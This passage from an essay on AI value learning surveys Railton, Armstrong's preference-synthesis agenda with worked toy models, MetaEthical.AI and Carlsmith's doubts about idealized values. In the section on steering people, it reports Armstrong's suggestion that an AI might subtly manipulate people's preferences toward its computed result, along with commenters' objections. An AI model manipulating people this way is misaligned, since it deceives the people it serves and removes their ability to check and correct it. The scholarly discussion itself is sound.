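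*Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that the treatment works by conditioning rather than by reasoning, so it can separate psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones but not rational from irrational ones. This matters less here, because a procedure based on reasoning could leave Colin out. But conditioning can also weaken a desire worth keeping. Suppose a woman who wants to give a kidney to a stranger pictures the surgery every morning until she can't face it, though she has learned nothing new about whether she should donate.

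### Railton's ideal advisor

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines an advisor instead. Lonnie is traveling abroad, feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, which people often can't detect by introspection, or that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus is the same man with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and no faults in his reasoning about how to get what he wants. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place, and the answer is clear fluids. Railton doesn't ask what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, because someone who already knows everything has different needs and wouldn't want a guidebook, for example.

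An advisor like this could use every kind of evidence in this subject. Ruth-Plus would know about the bus journeys, the drop in Ruth's shoulders and the story about the jokes, and how far to trust each.

Lonnie can also improve his desires without an advisor. He drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he notices a sign for 7-Up, drinks several bottles because the taste is familiar, and wakes up feeling better. After a few more trips like this he has a settled liking for clear drinks when he is ill abroad, and he may have no idea where it came from. Railton thinks people learn much of what is good for them this way. Ruth may have learned in a similar way to visit Colin after draining weeks. Railton also mentions that people unconsciously make their company unpleasant to those they don't enjoy, so she may even have discouraged Meg without meaning to.

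Railton warns that this kind of learning is unreliable, and that someone can live out a normal life without recognizing some of her most fundamental interests. His account also concerns what is good for a person, which may differ from what she cares about. For example, clear fluids are good for Lonnie even if he never comes to like them.

Giving someone the knowledge she would need to judge her wants may change them, and so may asking her to reflect on them. Railton concludes that anyone measuring people's interests needs a theory of how the measurement disturbs them.

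### Armstrong's synthesis

In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for turning one person's preferences into a single utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score. The agenda is the most detailed attempt to spell out the assumptions that his theorem with Mindermann showed are necessary.

The basic unit is a partial preference, which is a comparison, within a person's mental model of a situation, between two possibilities that differ in only one respect. In *Partial preferences and models*, for example, someone prefers to run or to walk while thinking only about a monster behind them or a friend they are due to meet. Such comparisons can be subconscious. The theorem concerns only behavior, so it does not rule out finding these comparisons inside the head. But Armstrong acknowledges that calling them the person's preferences is a normative assumption.

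A person makes very few of these comparisons at any given moment, so an observer has to prompt more of them by asking questions. A long conversation could create new preferences, so Armstrong proposes one-step hypotheticals, which are short questions that take the person only a little way from her normal state of mind. For example, an observer could ask Ruth, "Would you rather spend Saturday with Colin or Meg, if you'd had a bad week?" The question asks only for a comparison, so she can answer it without knowing why she favors Colin.

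People reach some answers through a chain of reasoning rather than a single comparison. *Simple and composite partial preferences* considers whether to give up a life to save a valuable relic in a cathedral. The answer depends on several smaller judgments, such as how much visitors would enjoy the cathedral without the relic. The observer should look for the simple preferences behind such an answer.

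Each partial preference then gets a weight based on how strongly the person feels it. Armstrong would give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, because people's concepts may not work properly there. The next step is to group similar preferences and extend them to new cases. A fear of being mugged in a particular alley might become a general aversion to violence and theft.

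Finally, the method adds everything up, which Armstrong expects to produce compromises, such as having an altruist with murderous urges do charity work and play aggressive online games. But *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* describes a case in which simple addition gave two options the same score, even though the person preferred one of them in the only direct comparison.

*Full toy model for preference learning* uses a different formula, which finds scores that fit all the comparisons reasonably well. An imaginary robot sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. It prefers a cube in the right bin to a cube in the wrong bin with a weight of 20, and a cube in the right bin to one on the floor with a weight of 12. If the floor scores zero and the wrong bin scores as far below zero as the right bin scores above it, the first comparison implies that the right bin is worth 10 and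 the second implies 12. The formula gives the right bin a score of 10.46.

The robot also has meta-preferences, which raise or lower the weights of its other preferences. One, with a weight of 2, is that only the bins should matter. This removes two weak preferences about the conveyor belt, which had weights of 2 and 1. Another, with a weight of 1, is that cubes and eggs should count equally. This narrows the gap between the robot's strongest preference about cubes and the matching one about eggs, changing their weights from 20 and 17 to 19 and 18.

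### An unwanted fear of flying

Armstrong mentions people who are afraid of flying and would rather not be. Suppose Owen lives in London and his daughter in Milan. He always spends a day on trains to see her. He says this is because planes frighten him, and he wishes they didn't.

But Owen also takes slow trains to towns that have no airport, and keeps his phone in his bag all the way. Suppose he values hours when nobody can reach him and has never noticed this. Here are some invented weights, with a meta-preference of 4 against letting fear decide where he goes:

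| | Original weight | Fear lowered by 4 | Fear and quiet both lowered by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time with his daughter (favors plane) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fear of planes (favors train) | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Quiet hours (favors train) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total for plane | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total for train | 9 | 5 | 1 |

In the middle column, the train is still the better choice, though mostly because of the quiet. In the last column, the observer believes Owen's explanation and treats his whole liking for trains as fear. The method then picks the plane, and Owen loses something he cares about.

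Mixed evidence could help separate the two. An observer could ask Owen, "If flying didn't scare you at all, which would you take?" But he might be bad at imagining himself without the fear, so relying on his answer alone would be unwise. She could also check whether his heart races when he imagines takeoff but not when he imagines a long journey, and look at his trips to towns without airports.

The meta-preference still matters. If his daughter has a baby and the weight on time with her rises to 6, the plane wins by 6 to 5. His fear at its original strength would have kept him on the train. But if the fear had started at 10, lowering it by 4 would have left it strong enough to keep him from flying.

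Removing a fear completely can also be a mistake. Armstrong notes that people on an amusement park ride don't want to be crippled by fear, but they don't want the ride to feel perfectly safe either.

Under this arithmetic, Huck's feeling for Jim could outweigh his low opinion of that feeling. Armstrong says that a weak wish to live up to some formal standard need not overrule a strong love for someone, or empathy for an enemy. A strong prejudice would also be protected in this way. The method removes preferences that rest on factual mistakes, but Armstrong accepts that a bigoted person's synthesis will be bigoted.

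The result is therefore less idealized than CEV, which Armstrong defended in an interview with the Future of Life Institute. A person reaches reflective equilibrium when her preferences and her opinions about them all fit together. Very simple preferences fit together easily, so Armstrong thinks that aiming for equilibrium risks throwing away much of what people value. He considers that a bigger danger than leaving some inconsistencies in the result.

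### Finding the pieces

In Armstrong's scheme, choices, statements and bodily signals are clues to the comparisons in someone's head. This gives an observer a principled way to decide how much to trust each one. For example, what a man says in private to a friend is decent evidence of his mental model, while what he says in court may not be. Armstrong hopes that much better brain scanners might one day detect the comparisons directly.

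For now the weights would have to come largely from asking people. A commenter on *Full toy model for preference learning* points out that people have trouble using a consistent scale for things that differ enormously in value, and don't realize it. The commenter would like a model that learned about such errors from evidence other than survey answers. A system that compared Owen's ratings with his bookings would be a modest example.

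June Ku's MetaEthical.AI, also from 2019, starts from the brain. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the brains in it. The AI looks for a decision procedure that matches how a particular brain works, describes its behavior compactly and makes the person as reasonable as possible. It then finds the standards this person uses to decide what to value, and works out what they imply. A value the person can't put into words would still count if it played a role in the brain's decisions. But making the person "as reasonable as possible" is another normative assumption, and it could lead the AI to interpret the gambler's lapse as a sensible choice. The method also can't be tried on a real brain, because nobody has a complete model of one.

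*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* doubts that such hand-built schemes are the right approach. In image recognition, large models with plenty of computing power beat systems whose parts people had designed to be understandable, and the same may happen with learning values. The paper also argues that people are poor guides to how their own preferences should fit together, and often say things about this that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. This second criticism identifies the weakest point of meta-preferences. Owen's wish to be rid of his fear was easy to interpret, but someone might sincerely tell an AI to ignore every preference she couldn't justify. That rule would delete the values she can't articulate, and the only protection in Armstrong's method is that strong preferences can survive it.

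### When the methods disagree

Armstrong compares the usual ways of finding out what people value to weather instruments. In a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms, measuring air pressure, wind, cloud or temperature gives the same information. Once the town gets rain or mild cloudy days, the readings no longer agree. Similarly, choices, statements, regret and idealized reflection roughly agree in ordinary life, because people who regret something tend to say so and avoid doing it again. A powerful AI could put people in situations where these measures disagree. We might want it to, since ending severe poverty, for example, would create a very unfamiliar world.

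Suppose Ruth could spend her evenings with an artificial companion that never asked anything of her. She might choose it over Colin most nights, say that she would rather see Colin, and have no regrets. After a century of reflection, she might want something else. A vote among these four results would be arbitrary, because adding another survey could change the outcome. The methods deserved trust because they seemed to measure the same thing, but they no longer seem to in this case.

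Daniel's lunches show that the methods can disagree in ordinary life too, and Armstrong gives other examples. Some of the Chicago White Sox were trying to lose baseball games in 1919, so anyone who assumed they wanted to win would have been wrong about their goals. People usually know when to discount evidence like this, but they can't state the rule they use, and they don't always agree. Armstrong concludes that we need a theory of what values are, which would explain why each method fails when it does.

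A critic replied that we could leave this to the idealized people, since we could hardly do better now than wise, well-informed versions of ourselves who had spent ages trying to work out what human values are. Another commenter added that the idealized people could isolate parts of their own process and check those parts for faults. Armstrong calls the critic's reply an almost fully general counterargument, since it would excuse us from solving anything. He also worries that the idealized people might notice a problem only after they had changed themselves, or that social pressure among them might lead them astray. He would settle questions about values early, while we still know whose values they are, and leave the technical problems for later.

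Neither side has shown that its order is safer. But the dispute matters for inarticulate values, because people who reason their way out of a feeling might no longer be able to consult it. Recording evidence of the feeling before they start reasoning would make them less likely to lose it.

### Extending a value to new cases

A theory of values may still not determine what Ruth wants from an artificial companion. If she has never compared a machine with a friend, she may have no partial preference between them. In the interview, Armstrong said that contradictory and changeable values are relatively easy to deal with, and that the hard part is values that don't cover the situation at all. His example is an elected leader who starts behaving like a tyrant. People have views about tyrants and about elected leaders, but this case involves both.

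The sorting robot has the same difficulty when purple objects arrive. It could ignore them, treat a purple cube as partly a red one, or use two spare bins for things in between. Color doesn't help it classify a purple object with twenty flat faces. This robot happens to give weight to sharp edges, so it treats the object as more like a cube, but another robot might group it with the eggs.

Armstrong expected machine learning to extend people's preferences to new cases. A critic objected that some preferences can't be extended without solving a philosophical problem. For example, someone may value happy conscious experiences without being able to tell which physical systems have them. More examples of their choices would not help, because they don't know the answer either. The critic suggested studying how people do philosophy, so that an AI could learn to do it. Armstrong grouped the problem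 with that of working out what people's concepts refer to, and agreed that standard machine learning could not yet solve it.

Until someone solves this, Armstrong favors caution in situations where our moral categories stop working. For Ruth, that might mean offering the artificial companion without letting it replace her Saturdays, and checking how she feels after a few months.

### Steering people toward the answer

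Suppose an AI has worked out Ruth's preferences and tells her the result. Armstrong predicts that she will reject it, because people dislike having values imposed on them, even values they would otherwise accept. He suggests letting people help build the synthesis so that they feel it is theirs. He also suggests, more controversially, that we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people's preferences toward the result if we were confident it was safe.

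A commenter asked why the AI shouldn't just let people object and change the result. If they found out that it was manipulating them, they would trust it less and might rebel more. Manipulation would also weaken the evidence. Ruth's reaction to a description of her values is one of the few checks on whether the description is right, and an AI that can manipulate her into agreeing loses that check. If she refuses, she might be stubborn, or the AI might have mistaken a fear for a love of quiet. The AI's confidence in its synthesis doesn't settle which, because a mistaken AI could be just as confident.

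Yudkowsky was stricter about people helping each other. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are too bad at extrapolating their friends' wishes and too fond of interfering. Yudkowsky did not apply this rule to a powerful AI, but it seems sensible for any system whose accuracy nobody has established.

### Is there one right idealization?

Joe Carlsmith raises a more basic doubt in *On the limits of idealized values*. He had been inclined to accept that what you should value depends on what an idealized version of you would value, but he finds three problems with this view, which he calls circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

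Indeterminacy arises because there are many ways to improve a person, and they may lead to different results. Ruth might reach different views about Colin depending on the order in which she read the same hundred books. Railton had noticed this possibility. He thought a definite answer might exist if the order in which someone's beliefs changed made no difference in the end, but he called that "a big 'if'".

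Letting Ruth choose the best way to improve herself would be circular. Her choice would reflect her current values, including any she has misdescribed. An improved Ruth might choose better, but someone would first have to decide how to improve her.

Treating your values as something for an imaginary person to report raises a worry about passivity. If Ruth-Plus would take the job abroad and another equally well-informed Ruth would stay near Colin, Ruth can't learn what to do from any further fact about either of them, and she has to decide which of them to become.

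Carlsmith concludes that the view can't supply a single authoritative standard of value without some strong assumptions about where different idealizations would lead. Mixed evidence doesn't remove this difficulty. Ruth can learn from it that she goes to Colin for rest, and that a procedure that left this out has made a mistake about her, but she can't learn from it how much rest should matter to the person she wants to be.
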